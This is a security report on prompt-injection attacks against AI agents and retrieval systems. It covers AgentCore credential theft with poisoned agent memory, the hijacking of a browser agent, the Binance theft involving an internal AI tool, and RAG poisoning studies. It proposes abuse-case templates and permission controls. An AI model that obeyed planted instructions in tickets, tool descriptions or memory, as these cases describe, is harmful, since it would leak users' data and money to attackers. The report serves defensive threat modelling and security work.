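| Read sessions and events | Read users' private conversations |
| Create and delete events | Changed conversation histories and long-term memory |
| Retrieve secrets | Obtained keys for connected services |

The attack could outlast the stolen credentials, which expire within hours, because the researchers also wrote to other agents' long-term memory. They added instructions to visit a web address before every answer and follow the directions there. Whoever controlled that address could keep steering the agents, while employees went on using what looked like their usual assistant.

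The demonstration has two limits. The researchers typed the request themselves, so this was direct prompt injection, although planted text that persuaded an agent to make the same request should have the same effect. They also attacked an agent they had built, so the result is weak evidence of how often a company's own agent would comply. However, once the credentials were out, ordinary software could carry out the rest of the attack, so the later damage did not depend on the model.

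Zenity reported the credential problem to AWS on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. In February AWS switched to a newer version of the metadata service, which requires an extra step before it releases credentials. This made the attack harder but didn't change what stolen credentials could do. AWS closed the first report in April as "informative". The role's permissions were the same when Zenity checked again on 22 June, but by 29 September the default role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS's main secret store.

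AWS does not accept that this was a vulnerability, and a spokesperson told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". This partly answers the complaint, since customers could always replace the default role with a narrower one. But the default applies to customers who haven't done so, and AWS did eventually narrow it. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, had also found the permissions too broad, showing that the roles created by AWS's starter toolkit made a full attack chain possible. *AgentCore or AgentSore* (Torkura, 2026) followed with a practical demonstration in June, and notes that AWS's documentation now describes automatically created roles as suitable for development and testing.

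AWS itself recommends the missing control, which is to start an agent's role with no permissions, add only what each task requires, and set a limit on its permissions that holds even if someone later edits the agent's policies. With such a role, the hijacked agent would still have leaked its credentials, but they would have given access only to that agent's own resources. Teams that deployed agents before the change should check which permissions their existing roles have.

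### Binance: an AI tool inside a large theft

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance. Stone (2026) reports in *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance* that the FBI attributed the theft two days later to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group. The group usually gets in by posing as a recruiter and sending the target a coding test or app containing malware.

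Binance's investigation, published in early November, describes a similar attack. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the attackers used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and an internal AI tool. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that engineers' computers had been compromised for months before the theft and that the unauthorised withdrawals went on for nearly four hours. Binance covered most of the loss with its own money. It had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), or about 95%, according to Stone.

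Accounts of the AI tool's part in the theft differ. EconoTimes reports that internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. The attackers would then still have had to get from an engineer's device to the money. Radar Digital reports that they used one tool to reach the wallet systems themselves, which would mean that an AI tool had a path to the wallets.

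These descriptions also fit two different kinds of attack. The thieves may have planted text that the tool read, which would make this a far larger indirect prompt injection than any known case. Or they may have used the tool from an engineer's compromised computer, in which case it followed requests from an apparently authorised employee and no planted text was needed. The tool's logs and exact permissions would settle the question, but they are not public. For now, the theft is evidence that an internal AI tool can be useful to an intruder, but it is only a possible example of indirect injection.

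In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal says the only new element was the victim's use of an AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI. This is a better summary than the headline of Landymore (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, which blames employees for "vibe coding", or having AI write software from plain-language requests. The fake interview and the tampered download are old methods, and attackers who control engineers' computers for months may find another route to the wallets. The public evidence does not show whether the AI tool saved the attackers time or gave them access they could not otherwise have had.

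Two controls would have helped, whether the thieves steered the AI tool with planted text or a stolen login. The first was to deny the tool permission to reach wallet engineers' devices or wallet systems, which would have made it of little use to the thieves. The second was a hard limit on withdrawals, enforced by a system that neither the engineers' computers nor the tool could change. The thieves took $6.34 billion in just under four hours, an average of more than $26 million a minute, so a limit would have reduced the loss even after everything else had failed.

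### What is known about criminal use

None of these cases is a confirmed criminal use of indirect injection. Researchers have shown many times that criminals could use it, but there is little public evidence that they did in 2026.

In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets included Anthropic's Claude browser extension and an agent's memory. Zenity Labs lists more attacks. In one demonstration, a single comment planted on the social network X hijacked ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The agent sent phishing messages to the victim's WhatsApp contacts and placed an Amazon order on the victim's card. In another, the researchers took data from Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product, by planting text through a web form for sales enquiries. Researchers carried out all these attacks,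 but criminals would want to do the same things.

Zenity also describes real attackers who exploited an ordinary software flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests from a company's applications to different AI models. A known weakness in its administration interface let someone with a low-privilege account take over the whole server. TraderTraitor's use of fake recruiters is another conventional method that still works. Criminals with methods like these have less reason to spend time on planted text that a good model usually ignores.

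Stolen money is also easier to see in the public record than stolen information. Anyone can watch cryptocurrency move on a public ledger, and blockchain analysts had linked the Binance theft to TraderTraitor before the FBI did. A successful attack like EchoLeak would have left every document in place. To confirm a criminal case, investigators would need the planted text, a record that it was in the agent's context, and the calls or web requests that followed. Few companies will have all of these unless they decided in advance to keep them.

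The table compares the four cases. The Binance row is less certain than the others because it is still unexplained how the attackers controlled the AI tool.

| Case | Entry point | Authority | Exit | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (demonstration, 2025) | An email that retrieval added to the context | The employee's access to email, files and chats | An image address that the browser loaded automatically | A strict list of outside addresses allowed in answers, with no forwarding services |
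| GitHub MCP (demonstration, 2025) | An issue in a public repository | One token for all of the user's repositories | A public pull request | A token limited to the repository in use |
| AgentCorruption (demonstration, 2026) | A chat message to a public agent | A default role covering every agent in the account and region | A web request carrying the agent's credentials | A role that starts with no permissions, and no access to credentials through the agent's tools |
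| Binance (theft, 2026) | A fake interview and a tampered developer tool; how the attackers controlled the AI tool is not public | Engineers' computers and an internal AI tool with a path towards the wallets | Cryptocurrency withdrawals over nearly four hours | No path from the AI tool to wallet engineers or systems, and an independent withdrawal limit |

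## How does a team write abuse cases for an AI feature?

In all four attacks above, someone used permissions they had not been given, and data or money then left through an unguarded channel. An abuse case describes such an attack before anyone has carried it out. The format predates language models and needs only small changes for agents.

### Where the idea comes from

Software teams often describe a feature as a use case, a complete interaction between a system and someone outside it, such as withdrawing money from a cash machine. McDermott and Fox adapted the format to attacks in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis* (December 1999). They defined an abuse case as a complete interaction that harms the system, one of its users, or someone with a stake in it. They wanted a description that developers and customers could follow without learning the mathematical models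 that security specialists used.

McDermott and Fox say an abuse case has to end in actual harm. In their example, an attacker who obtains a secret session key has not completed an abuse case until they use or publish the key. By this rule, "the shop pays a man for a kettle that never broke" is an abuse case, but "the model follows a planted instruction" is not. McDermott and Fox also ask for the least privilege needed to cause the harm, because an attacker with total control of a machine can do anything. In the shop, that privilege is an ordinary customer's right to file a ticket.

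Abuse cases describe each attacker's resources, skills and aims, because a defence may stop one attacker and not another. In one example, a "Script Kiddie" borrows other people's tools and gives up after about 24 hours, while a funded professional may spend 90 days on one target. A short encryption key might stop the first attacker but not the second. Similarly, a model with a 2% attack success rate within 15 attempts offers little assurance against someone who can make thousands of attempts. A gateway that refuses refunds on other people's orders stops both attackers.

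Sindre and Opdahl introduced the misuse case, a close relative of the abuse case, in 2000. Their later paper, *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, gives it a detailed written template, with an online shop as the example, and separates requirements from design. Not refunding strangers is a requirement, and how the shop prevents such refunds is a design decision. A team that starts with the countermeasure can miss a cheaper one, or later forget why the countermeasure exists.

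OWASP's *Abuse Case Cheat Sheet* describes a workshop for writing abuse cases and suggests four hours as a starting point. Business staff explain each feature, people with experience of attacking software propose attacks, and technical leads judge whether the countermeasures are feasible. The group then decides whether to address each case or accept the risk, and records the reason for any risk it accepts.

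### Threat lists and user stories

A user story describes something to build, such as "As a customer, I want my money back for a cracked kettle". The matching abuse story might be "As an attacker, I get a refund on an order that Maria did not place". Developers cannot schedule an abuse story as work, so OWASP SAMM's *SAMM Agile Guidance*, part of a framework for secure software development, normally keeps abuse stories out of the list of planned work. The controls that prevent the abuse go into the acceptance criteria of the refund user story, so developers cannot finish the feature without them.

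A threat list starts from known attacks rather than the product. *LLM Attack Vector Checklist for Threat Modeling* (Mr-Akuma, 2026) collects hundreds of them. One entry covers whether tickets and emails can become instructions to the model, and another covers whether an agent can start a payment without strong approval. In the shop's case, tickets and emails can become instructions and this will not change, so the first entry gives developers nothing to do. The abuse case connects the two entries and adds whose order it is, how much money is at stake and which check would refuse the payment. A long checklist is more useful after the team has drafted its cases, to find sources it forgot.

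### The template

The template below combines fields from these works and adds an owner for each control.

| Field | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A short code, repeated in the policy rules, tests and alerts that deal with the case |
| Feature | The ordinary function that the attacker exploits |
| Attacker | Who they are, what they control, and their time, skill and aim |
| Entry point | Where their text enters the model's context |
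| Authority reached | The tool, data or trust that they could not use directly |
| Steps | The shortest path from the entry point to the harm |
| Harm | The worst loss, in terms that business staff use |
| Preventing control and owner | The check outside the model that breaks the path, and the team responsible for it |
| Detection | The record or alert that would reveal an attempt |
| Test | An action, and the result that counts as a pass |
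| Residual risk | What remains possible, who accepted it and why |
| Mapping | The matching entry in an OWASP list or in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems |

A named owner matters because different teams often run the gateway, the help centre and the payment system. The owner is responsible for noticing changes like the extra permission that made Hardy's compiler dangerous.

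Mappings should include the category's name and the list's edition, because the numbers change between editions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite unbounded consumption, where an attacker runs up costs, as LLM10. SC Media reports that it is sixth in the 2026 list and that improper output handling is last.

### From sixty combinations to nine cases

A team finds abuse cases by listing every source of text that a stranger can write, every permission the agent has, and every way data can leave the system, then examining each combination. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use a fuller version, a graph that runs from the attacker's text through the model to a tool call and its effect, with the attacker's technique and its preconditions marked on each link.

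Suppose that the shop's suppliers can edit the help pages for their own products, and that the shop rents its email tool from an outside company, which runs it on an MCP server. The lists for the assistant are then:

| Sources | Authorities | Exits |
|---|---|---|
| The current customer's ticket | Search over past tickets and help documents | The answer on the web page, with any links and images |
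| Other customers' past tickets | Order lookup (`get_order`) | Email (`send_email`) |
| Delivery notes in order records | Refunds (`issue_refund`) | Refund payments |
| Help documents | The shop's name, which the assistant uses in answers and emails | |
| The email tool's description | | |

A team could easily overlook the assistant's authority to speak in the shop's name, because it doesn't appear in any permission setting. Customers believe what the assistant tells them, so an attacker who can change its answers can deceive them. If the assistant had a long-term memory, the team would list it in two columns, as an authority because the assistant writes to it and as a source because the assistant reads from it.

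Five sources, four authorities and three exits make 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. The team can reduce them in three steps:

1. **Remove impossible pairs.** Refunds can leave only as payments, and nothing else can leave that way. This leaves 7 of the 12 pairs of authority and exit, or 35 combinations with the five sources.
2. **Merge sources with the same writer.** In normal use the assistant looks up only the current customer's orders, so the ticket and the delivery note come from the same person. Merging them leaves 28.
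3. **Merge combinations that need the same controls.** A check on the refund request works equally well whether the instruction came from a ticket or a help page. This leaves nine cases.

| Case | What goes wrong | Combinations | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Private tickets reach an outsider through an answer | 3 | Search returns only what this customer may read; answers load nothing from unapproved addresses |
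| 2 | Private tickets leave by email | 3 | The same limit on search; email goes only to the customer's address on file |
| 3 | Order details reach an outsider through an answer | 3 | The order must belong to the customer; answers load nothing from unapproved addresses |
| 4 | Order details leave by email | 3 | The order must belong to the customer; email goes only to the address on file |
| 5 | The shop refunds a stranger | 3 | The order must belong to the customer |
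| 6 | The assistant emails scams to outsiders in the shop's name | 3 | Email goes only to the address on file |
| 7 | An answer repeats false information that someone planted | 2 | Answers draw only on documents that staff have approved |
| 8 | A customer talks the assistant into promising a discount | 1 | None before release; staff decide whether to honour it |
| 9 | The email tool's description changes after approval and steers the assistant | 7 | The gateway blocks a tool whose description has changed |

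None of these steps requires the team to guess that an attack is unlikely. McDermott and Fox would count two password thefts as one case if they differ only in the command program used, but they urge caution about discarding a case as improbable.

This method finds cases where a stranger gains authority, but it can miss cases where customers abuse the authority they already have. For these, the *Abuse Case Cheat Sheet* passes on a simple technique, which is to write down the normal use and insert the word "not" wherever it fits. In this example, the normal use is that the assistant refunds an order that the customer placed, that arrived damaged, and that is less than thirty days old. Negating the first condition gives case 5 again. Negating the others gives a customer who lies about the damage and one who claims too late. The gateway can check the date, but it can't check whether the kettle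 was damaged, and neither could the human staff who handled refunds before.

The team should update the lists when the feature changes. *SAMM Agile Guidance* recommends checking whether each new story adds a component, a data flow or a trust boundary, and occasionally redoing the whole analysis because small mistakes accumulate. A tool that changes delivery addresses would add both an authority and an exit, since an attacker could have goods sent to an address they chose. The number of combinations would rise from 60 to 5 × 5 × 4 = 100.

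### Three completed cases

Case 5 is the planted ticket from the start of the report.

| Field | SUPPORT-05: a ticket sends a refund to a stranger |
|---|---|
| Feature | Refunds for damaged goods |
| Attacker | A man with a customer account. He can file many tickets, has little technical skill and wants money |
| Entry point | A past ticket that search adds to another customer's context. Variants: the current ticket, a delivery note, a help document |
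| Authority reached | `issue_refund`, with the shop's credentials |
| Steps | He files a ticket that reads like a notice from management. Maria reports her cracked kettle, and search retrieves his ticket. The model requests a refund on his order as well as hers, and the shop pays both |
| Harm | The price of his order, repeated for every order he names |
| Preventing control and owner | The gateway refuses a refund unless the order belongs to the customer whose ticket is open and the total stays within the price paid. Owner: payments team |
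| Detection | An alert on any refund request for another customer's order, with a list of the documents in the context |
| Test | During Maria's session, send the gateway a refund request for the man's order. Pass: the gateway refuses and no money moves |
| Residual risk | Customers can still lie about their own goods. The head of support accepts this up to £50 an order, and staff review larger refunds |
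| Mapping | ASI01 (agent goal hijack), ASI02 (tool misuse), December 2025 edition |

The test sends the request directly to the gateway. A test that relied on the planted ticket to trick the model would pass whenever the trick failed, even if the gateway's check were switched off.

In case 7, the attacker changes what the assistant tells customers.

| Field | SUPPORT-07: a planted help document changes an answer |
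|---|---|
| Feature | Answers to questions about returns |
| Attacker | Someone who has taken over a supplier's account in the help centre, can edit pages about its kettles and wants card details |
| Entry point | A help page that search retrieves |
| Authority reached | The shop's name |
| Steps | The attacker adds a false telephone number for refunds to the page. Maria asks how to get her money back. The assistant gives her the number, and she reads out her card details to whoever answers |
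| Harm | Customers lose money, and the shop has to compensate them |
| Preventing control and owner | Search uses only page versions that the shop's staff have approved. Owner: help-centre editor |
| Detection | An alert on any answer with a telephone number or web address that is not on the shop's own list |
| Test | Edit a page through a test supplier account, then ask about it. Pass: the answer uses the last approved version |
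| Residual risk | A reviewer may miss a plausible error, such as a wrong return period. The editor accepts this and checks a sample of answers each month |
| Mapping | ASI06 (memory and context poisoning), December 2025 edition |

A tool gateway would not help here, because the assistant is allowed to search the help pages and answer Maria. A filter for planted instructions could also miss the page, because it contains only a false statement.

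Case 9 begins with a tool the shop has already reviewed. Agents read tool descriptions while they run, so a server can change its behaviour without any change to the application that calls it, as NHI Management Group's *Agentic supply chain security is now part of identity governance* explains.

| Field | SUPPORT-09: a tool's description changes after approval |
|---|---|
| Feature | Emails to customers |
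| Attacker | A skilled intruder who controls the outside company's email server and wants customer data |
| Entry point | The description of `send_email`, which the server supplies |
| Authority reached | `get_order` |
| Steps | The shop approves the tool. Months later the intruder adds a sentence to its description that tells agents to include the full order record in every email. The model complies, and the records pass through the intruder's server |
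| Harm | The home address and order details of every customer who receives an email, until someone notices |
| Preventing control and owner | The gateway compares the description and parameters with the approved copy, and blocks the tool if they differ. Owner: platform team |
| Detection | An alert on any difference |
| Test | Change one word of the description on a test server. Pass: the gateway blocks the tool, and the model never receives the new text |
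| Residual risk | The server can misuse ordinary emails without changing its description. The head of support accepts this for names and order numbers |
| Mapping | ASI04 (agentic supply chain vulnerabilities), December 2025 edition |

The recipient check from case 4 would not stop this attack, because every email goes to the right customer and the data leaks on the way.

### Which cases block a release

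The *Abuse Case Cheat Sheet* rates cases with CVSS, a standard severity score from 0 to 10, and lets risk staff adjust the score to match the real business impact. Sindre and Opdahl suggest weighing the likely loss against the cost of prevention. For case 5, a team can estimate that loss with the earlier formula for successful attacks. If the assistant reads 2,000 documents a day and 1 in 10,000 carries an attack, it will face 73 attacks a year. About 2.3 of them would succeed at the 3.1% rate measured for GPT 5.6 Sol. The shop would lose about £86 a year if each success cost £38, or about £8,600 if each cost £3,800.

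Neither figure is clearly large enough to delay a launch, but both depend on uncertain assumptions. Both include only one refund per successful attack, although a hijacked assistant with no limit could keep issuing refunds. The share of planted documents is also a guess, and it could change within days if someone published a ticket that worked.

The worst loss is therefore a better basis for blocking a release. A case should block the release if a stranger could cause harm that the shop can neither undo nor cap, and no tested control outside the model prevents that harm. Under this rule, every case except the promised discount blocks the assistant's release. Six controls address all eight blockers: a limit on search, an ownership check on orders, a fixed email recipient, a list of approved addresses in answers, staff approval of documents, and a comparison of tool descriptions.

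Expected loss is still useful for deciding what to build first, and incident data supports starting with the tools. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared its members' judgement with thousands of recorded incidents when it updated its list for language models. In the announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says the two agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits the incidents in the previous section, where broad permissions led to much of the damage.

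Sometimes the cheapest control is to leave a function out. Sindre and Opdahl point out that the real cost of a function includes protection against the misuse it makes possible. If the shop's payment system sent Maria a standard confirmation, the assistant would not need `send_email`. That would remove cases 2, 4, 6 and 9 and two of the six controls, and Maria would lose only a more personal message.

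### STRIDE, MAESTRO and the OWASP Agentic Top 10

Microsoft engineers devised STRIDE in 1999. Its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team considers each of these threats for every component and data flow in a diagram of the system. STRIDE works well for the ordinary software around an agent, such as checking whether someone could forge a customer's session. The planted ticket is harder to classify. The man logs in as himself and nobody alters his ticket, so there is no spoofing or tampering in the usual sense. The refund is an elevation of privilege, but the team will see this only if it treats the model as a component that any text can steer.

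The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, published MAESTRO in 2025 for systems built from agents. It divides these systems into seven layers, including the underlying model, its data, the agent framework, the infrastructure and the wider ecosystem of agents. The layers help a team notice threats that the shop's three lists omit, such as a tampered model or a compromised monitoring system. A full seven-layer review is probably more than the team needs for one assistant with three tools, but it is worth the effort for a platform with many agents.

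The OWASP Agentic Top 10 is a list of risks, so it works best as a check on a finished set of abuse cases. Sotiropoulos and colleagues link most of its categories to a real incident or demonstration.

| Category | Example they give | In the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak | The planted ticket (case 5) |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Amazon Q | The wrongful refund (case 5) |
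| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials, no named incident | Access to every customer's orders (cases 3 and 4) |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP | The changed description (case 9) |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT | Does not apply, because no tool runs code |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Gemini's memory | The planted help page (case 7) |
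| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | None | Does not apply, because there is one agent |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | None | Missing: a false refund could trigger automatic stock orders |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | None | Missing: a persuasive explanation could lead staff to approve a large refund |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Replit | No attacker, but the same limits on tools apply |

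The check reveals two gaps. The more serious is ASI09, because case 5 relies on staff to review refunds above £50. If those staff see only the assistant's account of the claim, the man's ticket can influence them too. The team should add a case for this, with a control that shows reviewers the original ticket and order record.

The categories overlap, so they are a poor basis for counting risks. Sotiropoulos and colleagues classify the GitHub attack under supply chain vulnerabilities, but the planted issue also makes it a goal hijack, and the broad token makes it privilege abuse. An abuse case can record all three.

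### Do abuse cases find more flaws?

There is little evidence on how well these methods work. McDermott and Fox based their advice on what they called limited experience, including a model of their own teaching laboratory. Sindre and Opdahl had tried their template on several small examples and wrote that it still needed evaluation in industry. A master's thesis, *Industrial experiences with Misuse Cases* (2005), studied the method with one software development team through workshops and interviews. These can show whether developers find the method usable, but not whether it helps them find more flaws. *Combining Misuse Cases with Attack Trees and Security Activity Models* reports that experiments have found strengths and weaknesses in both misuse cases and attack trees, which are diagrams of the ways to reach an attacker's goal. On the wider benefit, it says only that their use "is believed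 to increase security awareness".

A team could gather better evidence by having two groups review the same feature, one with the template and one without, and comparing the flaws each group finds with those found in a later attack test. Until then, the main argument for abuse cases is that they take little effort and give the team something to test. The incidents in the previous section seem to support the method because each fits easily into the template's columns, although a row is much easier to fill in after an attack than before it.

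*SAMM Agile Guidance* warns against relying on abuse stories or threat modelling alone, because developers and testers find it hard to think like attackers. It recommends ready-made requirements that apply whenever a certain kind of work comes up. For agents, a story that adds a tool could automatically require an ownership check, a limit on amounts and a log of refused calls. Developers would then include these controls even if nobody in the workshop thought of the attack.

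### Can anyone list the attacks on an open-ended input?

An attacker can phrase an instruction in endlessly many ways, so a list of phrases to block can never be complete. The nine cases don't depend on phrasing. However the man words his ticket, the assistant has the same four authorities and three exits, and the ownership check gives the same result. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list for language models, takes a similar view in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, which calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can "access, decide and do".

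The more serious problem is that these finite lists may be incomplete. A team working from memory could easily have left the address of an image off its list of Copilot's exits. A team listing the authorities of an AgentCore agent with a web tool might not have known that the tool could fetch the agent's own cloud credentials. Teams should therefore build the lists from the running system, using the permissions attached to the agent's role, the tools registered at the gateway, and the addresses that the network and the web page allow.

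Even this is difficult for a tool that can run any command or contact any address, because one entry has to cover everything the tool can reach. The team can replace it with narrower tools, or restrict its network access until someone can list what it can still reach. If nobody can, the harm field has no upper limit, and the team has to delay the tool's release under the release rule above.

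## How does a retrieval pipeline exclude documents the user may not read and text an attacker planted?

Two of the six controls from the shop's abuse cases apply to search. It may return only what the current customer may read, and it may use only help pages staff have approved. These rules solve separate problems, because search must exclude another customer's private ticket even if it is honest, and a false help page even if everyone may read it.

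Before anyone asks a question, software collects documents from their source systems, splits them into passages called chunks, computes an embedding for each chunk and stores it in an index. For each search, it then ranks the nearest chunks and inserts the best few into the context. Documents the user may not read and text an attacker planted can both enter at any of these stages.

| Stage | How a user could see too much | How planted text could get through |
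|---|---|---|
| Collect | The collecting account can read more than any user | The source accepts text from strangers |
| Split | A chunk loses its document's permissions | A chunk loses the record of who wrote it |
| Embed | The embedding reveals something about the text | An attacker words a text to land near a common question |
| Index | Stored permissions go out of date | One planted text stays available to every later search |
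| Search | The query runs without the user's identity | The planted text matches better than honest ones |
| Rank | Forbidden results crowd out permitted ones | Several planted texts take all the places |
| Insert | A failed check lets a forbidden chunk through | The model believes or obeys the text |

### Why an index loses permissions

SharePoint, Microsoft's document store for companies, checks a person's permissions whenever they open a file. The program that builds a search index logs in with a service account, an identity for software, rather than as each employee. That account can read everything the index will contain. The program copies the text but not the permission checks. Unless someone rebuilds those checks for the index, the assistant becomes a confused deputy again, because every user searches with the service account's access.

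Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how one project rebuilt SharePoint permissions in a search index. SharePoint permissions pass down from a site to its folders and files, but a search index does not reproduce that hierarchy. The project's software worked out who could read each document and stored the identifiers of those users and groups beside the text. Every search then returned only documents whose list included the user or one of the user's groups. The project also limited the account that collected the documents to named sites. A common shortcut is to give that account access to every site in the company, which makes it a much better target for attackers.

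Splitting documents into chunks can undo this filtering. Microsoft warns in its Azure AI Search documentation that when an index holds chunks, the set-up must copy each document's sensitivity label to every chunk, or the search will not filter the chunks. A team that tests only with whole documents would miss this problem.

The filter also depends on knowing who is asking. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement*, a guide to its managed retrieval service, warns that the feature "does not constitute true authorization", because the service cannot verify the identity an application supplies. It matches users by email address, and a company may give a departed employee's address to someone new, who could then inherit the old permissions. The Microsoft project avoided this problem by storing permanent account identifiers. In either design, the application has to take the identity from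 the logged-in session. If the model could supply it, an attacker could plant text in a ticket that makes the model search under another user's identity.

### Filtering before search, after search, or by separate index

Suppose a search for Maria's question about her kettle returns the ten nearest chunks, and eight come from other customers' tickets. A filter that runs after the search drops those eight and leaves two, even if the index holds dozens of help pages that ranked just below them. A filter that runs before the search excludes every chunk Maria may not read, so the search returns ten that she may.

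A pipeline that filters after retrieval could compensate for the removed results by fetching more. If one result in five is permitted, fetching 50 yields ten permitted results on average, but if results are independent, it would still yield fewer than ten 44% of the time. Security is a more serious problem than missing results, because the forbidden chunks have already left the index and one faulty check would let them reach the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates filtering after retrieval as insufficient on its own.

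*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of retrieval defences, also concludes that late checks are far riskier than early ones. It cites a test in which the database enforced the rule for each row, and leakage between tenants (separate customers who share one system) fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That is a difference of about two queries, and zero leaks in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%, so the test alone is weak evidence. The better argument for putting the rule in the database is that it also covers queries where the developer forgot to add a filter.

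However, a filter described as running "before search" may actually run after the index scan. Searches of large indexes are usually approximate, to save time. pgvector, an extension that adds this kind of search to the PostgreSQL database, scans the index for candidates and then applies the filter. In an example from pgEdge's copy of the documentation, the default of 40 candidates and a condition that matches 10% of rows leave only four rows on average. Version 0.8.0 added scans that continue past the first batch, which PostgreSQL's release notice presents as a cure for "overfiltering". This design is safe because the forbidden rows never leave the database, but an assistant that sees four passages may give a poor answer.

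Separate indexes give the strongest isolation, because a search of one tenant's index cannot return another's documents. They work less well inside a company, where groups overlap. Ten departments can form 1,023 sets of readers (2¹⁰ − 1), and a document for several departments needs either its own index or several copies. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) proposes a compromise, grouping data by who may read it and copying or merging groups within a storage budget, but leaves revoking permissions to future work. AWS describes the opposite arrangement, one shared knowledge base in which a policy outside the application selects each user's filter.

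The example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines a filter at query time, a second check on the results, and a separate index for the most restricted documents. The shop has too many customers to give each one an index, so it should filter tickets by customer number. A company that sells the same assistant to many shops should give each shop its own index.

Some systems use a language model to judge what a user may see. In *ARBITER* (2025), the best model at checking finished answers was right 82% of the time, and another was right 52% of the time. Even the best model made too many errors to replace a direct comparison of two customer numbers.

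### Permissions that change or go missing

The index stores a copy of each document's permissions, which can become out of date. If SharePoint's administrators remove someone's access, that person may still find the document through the index until the next update. The customer in Microsoft's project accepted a limited delay. Azure AI Search's scheduled updates pick up changes to a file with its own permissions, but changes inherited from a folder or site need an explicit refresh. A contractor removed from a whole project site could therefore still find its files through search until that refresh runs.

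AWS's service narrows the gap with a second check. It filters on the stored permissions and then, for SharePoint and three other sources, confirms with the source that the user can still open each result. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls* for SharePoint, changes take effect within about two minutes. The second check can only remove results, so someone who has just gained access still has to wait for the next update. It is also unavailable for files in S3, Amazon's storage service, because S3 sources have no live permission system.

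Under deny by default, the search never returns a chunk that lacks permission data. Products differ on this, even within AWS. When a team turns on permission filtering for S3 files, one AWS service refuses to ingest any document without a permission entry. For Amazon Q Business, a workplace assistant now closed to new customers, *How Amazon Q Business connector crawls Confluence (Cloud) ACLs* states that documents indexed without permission lists "are considered public". If someone forgot to set permissions on a salary file, the first service would leave it out of the index, while Q Business would make it available to every user.

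A query that doesn't identify the user is as dangerous as a document with no permission list. Early preview versions of Azure AI Search returned every document if an application used its service key and sent no user token. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and a query without a token now returns only public documents. If the permission check fails, Azure returns an error instead of partial results. AWS's service omits the affected documents, often without an explicit error, so an expired certificate can remove every document from every user's results. This is better than a leak, but staff may be tempted to switch the filter off. AWS prevents this by making the setting permanent for each data source. Other teams could set an alert for a sudden fall in the number of results.

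### What embeddings reveal

A copy of the index can leak information even if it contains no text. Similar texts have nearby embeddings, so an intruder with access to the embedding model can test guesses. They could embed the sentence "the customer is asking for more time because she lost her job" and look for a stored embedding close to it. A close match suggests that such a ticket exists.

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular document is in a collection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists defences that suppress the signals it relies on, and forms of encryption that preserve the distances between embeddings so that search still works. These controls often make retrieval slower or less accurate. Most teams can start with the simpler step of applying the text's access and deletion rules to its embeddings, including those in backups.

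### How few planted texts it takes

None of this stops an attacker from planting text that the user is allowed to read. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed how little text is needed. In the paper's attack, the attacker chooses a question and a false answer and can add texts to the collection, but cannot read the collection or query the model. The search must return each planted text for the chosen question, and a model that reads the text must give the false answer. Zou and colleagues wrote a separate part of each text to meet each of these conditions.

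Researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions in each of three collections, which held 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Each planted text combined a false passage with text that matched the question, which helped the search find it. In the collection built on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the matching text alone succeeded 3% of the time and the false passage alone succeeded 69% of the time.

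The number of texts retrieved in the test favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five per question and the attacker had planted five, so in most cases the model received almost nothing else. A model given only false passages has little chance of detecting a contradiction.

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) repeated 13 attacks after adding more passages with the correct answer to each collection, so that these passages competed with the planted texts for those places. One of the attacks was CorruptRAG, which needs a single planted text per question and was introduced in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025).

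| Attack | Collection | Success, original collection | Success, with more correct texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions | 62% | 11% |
| PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA | 81% | 20% |
| CorruptRAG (stronger variant) | Natural Questions | 88% | 50% |
| CorruptRAG (stronger variant) | HotpotQA | 99% | 47% |

The shop could use this result by stating its refund policy on several approved pages instead of one. This helps less against CorruptRAG, and it might not help against a planted command, because the command is not an alternative answer to the question.

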